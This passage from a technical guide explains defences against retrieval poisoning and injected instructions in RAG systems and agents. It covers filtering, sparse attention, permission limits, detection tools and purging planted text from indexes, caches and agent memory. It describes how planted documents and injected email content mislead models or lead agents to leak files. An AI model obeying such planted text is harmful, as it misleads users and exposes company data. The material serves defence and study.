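3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers again using only that set.

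If three documents give 30 days and two give 90, the system keeps the three. The company in the travel example has only one policy and one note, so the two sets are tied at one document each and the search ranking decides between them. BM25 ranked the note first, so the defence would discard the approved policy. Ordering documents by approval instead of search score would keep the policy and discard the note. For company documents, Shen and colleagues suggest using details such as an author's seniority or the date of the last update, but the update date would favour the newer note.

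The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions about current events, with one planted document among ten.

| Planted document | No defence | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| False fact, ranked first | 45% | 70% |
| False fact, ranked last | 55% | 76% |
| Injected instruction, ranked first | 49% | 70% |
| Injected instruction, ranked last | 64% | 76% |

The defence lowered accuracy by one percentage point when no documents were planted. With ten documents and the small model Mistral-7B, it raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The model also reads most of the useful documents twice, which increases the bill for a company that pays by the word.

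Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that attackers planted at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. If the checker is perfect, the result holds as long as attackers planted fewer than half of the documents.

However, the proof counts only documents relevant to the question. In the three question sets tested, an average of 19% to 31% of retrieved documents contained the correct answer, or about two to three out of ten. One planted document alongside three useful ones makes up a quarter of the documents counted.

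A planted document that ranks first is harder to remove. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues use a version of the defence that samples from 50 documents and favours the higher-ranked ones. A planted document in first place survived the selection for 61.4% of questions, and one in last place for 0.8%. The defence also weakens as planted documents make up more of the list. With four of ten documents planted, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to about 52%, compared with about 26% under an older defence, RobustRAG. Questions that need facts from several documents are also a problem, because the first step may drop each document for containing only part of the answer.

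### Splitting or masking text during retrieval

*RAGPart & RAGMask* describes two defences that change the search, so the language model still runs only once per question. They work best against text tuned to an embedding model.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in different combinations. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. The engine searches each of the ten resulting sets of vectors and keeps the documents that appear most often.

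Averaging dilutes the effect of a tuned fragment. Suppose a combination can mislead the search only if it contains at least two tuned fragments. If two of the five fragments are tuned, three of the ten combinations can mislead the search, which is too few to win the vote. If three are tuned, seven combinations can, and the defence can fail. This assumes that averaging makes a single tuned fragment harmless, which may not hold for every embedding model. The defence also requires the engine to search ten times as many vectors.

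RAGMask starts with more candidate documents than the model will receive. In each document, it hides a few words at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding certain words makes the similarity drop sharply, RAGMask deletes those words and ranks the document again. Masking a 300-word chunk ten words at a time takes 30 extra embedding calculations, or 600 for a list of 20 such chunks.

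RAGPart and RAGMask both made searches return planted documents less often in tests with four embedding models and four kinds of attack. RAGPart blocked slightly more planted documents, while RAGMask lost fewer correct ones. The tests measured only retrieval, so they don't show how many wrong answers either defence prevents.

The researchers acknowledge that neither defence stops a document that plainly answers the question. Hiding "90" in the travel note would barely change its similarity to a question about travel reimbursement. Hiding "travel reimbursement" would lower the similarity sharply, but it would do the same for the approved policy.

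Filtering out strange-looking text doesn't solve this either. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In the same study, clean documents averaged 143, while one set of fluent planted documents averaged 74. A filter that rejected the text with the highest perplexity would have removed clean documents before these planted ones.

### Keeping documents apart inside the model

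A language model's attention mechanism lets each token draw on all the tokens before it. When a model reads five documents in a row, its internal representation of the fifth depends partly on the first four, so a planted document can affect how the model processes a legitimate one later in the sequence.

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) block attention between documents, so tokens in one document cannot draw on tokens in another. The question and the answer can still draw on all the documents. The change applies at inference and requires no retraining.

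They tested it on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also combined it with RAGDefender, a filter that uses similarities between retrieved documents to find planted ones. The table gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, with accuracy in brackets.

| Planted documents | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention | Sparse attention with RAGDefender |
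|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% (33%) | 17% (37%) | 17% (31%) |
| 1 of 10 | 36% (35%) | 10% (37%) | 6% (31%) |
| 2 of 5 | 52% (25%) | 39% (23%) | 16% (31%) |
| 3 of 10 | 55% (20%) | 43% (20%) | 14% (34%) |

Sparse attention more than halves the attack's success against one planted document, but it helps much less against two or three. Even with one planted document in five, accuracy rises by only 4 points while the attacker's success falls by 24. The model often avoids the attacker's answer but gives a different wrong one. Adding RAGDefender helps most when several planted documents resemble each other.

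The defence worked less well when the planted document was close in meaning to the honest ones. When one of five documents was planted, 23% of attacks succeeded with the closest planted documents and 15% with the most distant. The 90-day note is very close in meaning to the policy. Keeping the two apart would stop the note from affecting how the model represents the policy, but the model would still have to choose between 30 and 90 days.

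On clean documents, sparse attention lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points across three models. Training on 1,000 examples made up the loss and raised Llama's accuracy from 71% to 92%. Ordinary attention scored 78%, but it had no extra training on the task, so the comparison is uneven. Sparse attention requires control of the model's internals, so companies that use a model through an API can't add it themselves.

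### What an agent has permission to do

None of these defences stops every planted document, so a company also has to limit what an agent can do after reading one. Permission to act should come from the user's account and from fixed rules, never from a retrieved document.

If an agent acts on whatever it retrieves, anyone who can write to the store gains some of the agent's powers. Suppose 400 employees can edit the staff wiki but only three can approve expenses. If the agent approves claims according to whatever deadline it finds there, all 400 can change which claims the company pays. EchoLeak let someone without an account gain access to company data.

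The expense system can check the deadline itself, using a table that only finance can edit. If the limit is 30 days and the agent submits a claim on day 80, the system refuses the claim or sends it to finance, whatever the agent read. The table has to be separate from the retrieval store, because if the expense system looked up the limit with the same search, the note could still control the payment.

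A company can set different requirements for different actions:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the rules | Show the source and its approver |
| Draft an expense claim | The employee reviews it before submitting |
| Approve a claim | The expense system's own check passes |
| Email a file outside the company | The user confirms the file and the recipient |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Finance confirms with the supplier by a known phone number |

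Confirmation helps only if the person sees the facts behind the request. A message like "approve this claim, which is within the 90-day limit" repeats the error and makes it look routine. The screen should show the date of the trip and the limit from finance's table. The company should also require confirmation only for actions that matter, since people who receive dozens of requests a day will start approving them without reading.

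The company can guard against data theft by separating the abilities an attack needs. An outsider's email can cause an agent to leak a private file only if the agent reads the email, has access to the file and can send information out during the same task. An agent that summarises external email could run without access to private files, or without the ability to send messages or open web addresses. This makes some useful tasks slower, such as replying to a supplier with figures from an internal spreadsheet.

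These limits don't correct a wrong answer, so the company also has to find the document and remove it.

### Finding the document

A company can look for planted documents before anyone complains. Thornton proposes a measure called the query pattern differential, which compares how often searches return a document for sensitive and ordinary queries:

score = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + ordinary retrievals)

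A document returned for 18 queries about payments and 2 about other subjects scores 0.90. A score near 1 suggests that someone may have written the document only for sensitive questions.

The method worked much better on Wikipedia articles than on security posts. Thornton reports a best F1 score of 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most planted documents and raises few false alarms. When Thornton set the detector to flag one clean document in 10,000, it caught two thirds of the planted documents on Wikipedia but only one sixth of those among the security posts. That setting produced 7 to 10 false alarms a day on collections of 68,000 to 97,000 documents, and at the same rate a million documents would produce about 100 a day.

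The better result on Wikipedia is hard to explain, because searches there also returned the planted documents for most ordinary queries, which should have lowered their scores.

A legitimate document about payments can also score near 1. The travel policy and the note answer the same questions, so they would score about the same. The score is most useful for deciding which documents to check first, starting with high-scoring ones that have no approver in their provenance record.

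Many investigations will start when someone doubts an answer. The company can trace the answer only if it logged the query, the chunks the model received and the version of each chunk. An engineer can then give the model the question with each chunk alone and see which ones produce "90 days". With k = 5, this takes five short runs. Removing one chunk at a time is less reliable, because if two notes give the wrong limit, removing only one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

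Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, automate part of this work with a tool called TRACE. It calculates which words in each retrieved document most influence the model's output and raises an alert if the same influential words recur across several documents. They compared it with RAGForensics, an earlier tool that uses a language model to search for the source of an answer someone already doubts.

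At a sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and RAGForensics 85% to 99%. TRACE took about 1 second per question with two of the three models tested and 9 seconds with the third, while RAGForensics took 5 to 17 seconds. TRACE also identified at least part of the false answer in more than 70% of attacks, which could help an investigator search for other documents that repeat it.

Every test question had five planted documents. At the settings Chen and colleagues used, words have to recur in at least three documents, so a single travel note wouldn't trigger an alert. Clean documents that agree with each other can also trigger one. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised false alarms for 13% of ordinary questions and 39% of those where at least three clean documents supported the correct answer. The second figure comes from only 17 questions, each tested on three models. TRACE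 needs access to the model's internals, whereas an engineer can run the question on one chunk at a time with any model.

### Blocking, deleting and rebuilding

Once the company has identified a document, it should stop searches from returning it before working out how it got in. A sensible order is:

1. **Block the document.** Every search checks a block list before it selects the top-k, so another document can take the free place.
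2. **Save the evidence.** Keep a copy with its provenance record and the search logs, outside the store.
3. **Look for related documents.** Check what else came from the same account or source, and search for the same false claim in other words.
4. **Remove it at the source.** If the note stays on the wiki, the next scheduled crawl will add it again.
5. **Delete it from every index.** The word index, the embedding index and any replicas each need the deletion.
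6. **Rebuild.** Merge or recreate the indexes, along with any precomputed lists.
7. **Repeat the searches.** Run the original question and several rewordings, and check which documents reach the model.
8. **Correct the effects.** Tell the people who received the wrong answer, and review any actions that agents took because of it.

Blocking comes first because it is fast and easy to undo if the document turns out to be correct. Blocking the document's number isn't enough, since someone can upload the same text again under a new number. Adding the text's hash to the blocklist catches exact copies, but a copy with one word changed will still get through. If the company suspects a deliberate attack, it should also suspend write access for the account that uploaded the document.

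Deleting a document from an inverted index often only marks it as deleted, because removing it would mean editing the posting list for every different word it contains. The travel note has six different words, so its number appears in six posting lists. A 300-word chunk might appear in 150. Engines often store the gaps between document numbers, so removing document 1003 from the earlier list means changing 1000, 3 and 1 to 1000 and 4.

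Lucene writes its index in segments that it doesn't edit afterwards, so it records deletions separately and skips deleted documents during searches. When it later merges segments, it leaves those documents out of the new one. Many embedding indexes also mark vectors as deleted rather than removing them, because searches follow stored links between vectors, and removing one can break the path to others.

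Marking the note as deleted keeps it out of ordinary search results, but its text stays on disk until its segment is merged. A large segment with few deletions may not be merged for a long time. Administrators can force a merge, though rewriting a large index takes time and temporary disk space.

The deleted note also continues to affect other documents' scores, because Lucene counts documents marked as deleted in its word statistics until a merge removes them. Before the merge, the travel policy still scores 0.90 for "travel reimbursement rules". After the merge, the index has two documents and only one contains each query word, so the policy's score rises to 1.34. An engineer who compares scores before and after the merge could mistake the increase for a change to the policy.

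Shortcuts such as champion lists can keep hiding good documents after a bad one is deleted. In the earlier example, a champion list for "reimbursement" held an unreviewed note and the approved policy but left out the approved FAQ page. Deleting the note leaves only the policy on the list, and the FAQ page stays off until the company rebuilds the list.

Restoring a backup can bring the note back without its deletion mark. The company should therefore keep the block list outside the index and apply it after every restore, before an agent can search.

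### Copies in caches, summaries and agent memory

Deleting the note from the store doesn't delete text that other parts of the system made from it. Suppose an assistant answered "90 days" on Monday and saved the answer in a cache, so it could reply to the same question without another search. If the company deletes the note on Tuesday, an employee who asks on Wednesday may still get the saved answer. The company can clear the cache after each deletion, or store the index's version number with every answer and ignore answers from older versions.

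Summaries are harder to find because they have new wording and new document numbers. A weekly digest might turn "within 90 days" into "staff have about three months to claim", which neither a hash nor a search for "90 days" would find. If someone saves the digest to a shared drive, the next crawl adds it to the store as an ordinary staff document. An investigator might then mistake it for independent support for the note.

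Agent memory can keep the error in use for much longer. Once an agent has saved the 90-day limit, it doesn't need to search the company store again, so neither the block list nor the rebuilt index has any effect. An agent in the middle of a long task may also have the original note in its context, the text it is working from. The company should stop such tasks and restart them without the note.

To find these copies, the system has to record the sources of everything it generates. Here is a simple record for the travel note:

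| Item | Made from |
|---|---|
| Cached answer A | Travel policy, travel note |
| Weekly digest B | Travel note, parking page |
| Agent memory C | Weekly digest B |
| Draft email D | Agent memory C |

A search for items made directly from the note finds A and B. The system then has to search for items made from A and B, which finds C, and search once more to find D. If the agent saved the memory without naming the digest as its source, the search would stop at B.

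The record will also include items that the note didn't affect, because an answer that drew on five documents lists all five, even if only one supplied the deadline. Deleting everything in the record could destroy useful work, so the company can delete cached answers, regenerate summaries from the remaining documents, and ask a person to review saved memories. An expiry date on each memory limits how long a missed copy can last, but the agent then has to relearn correct facts too. When the agent copies or rewords a memory, the new version should keep the original expiry date, or the false deadline could last indefinitely.
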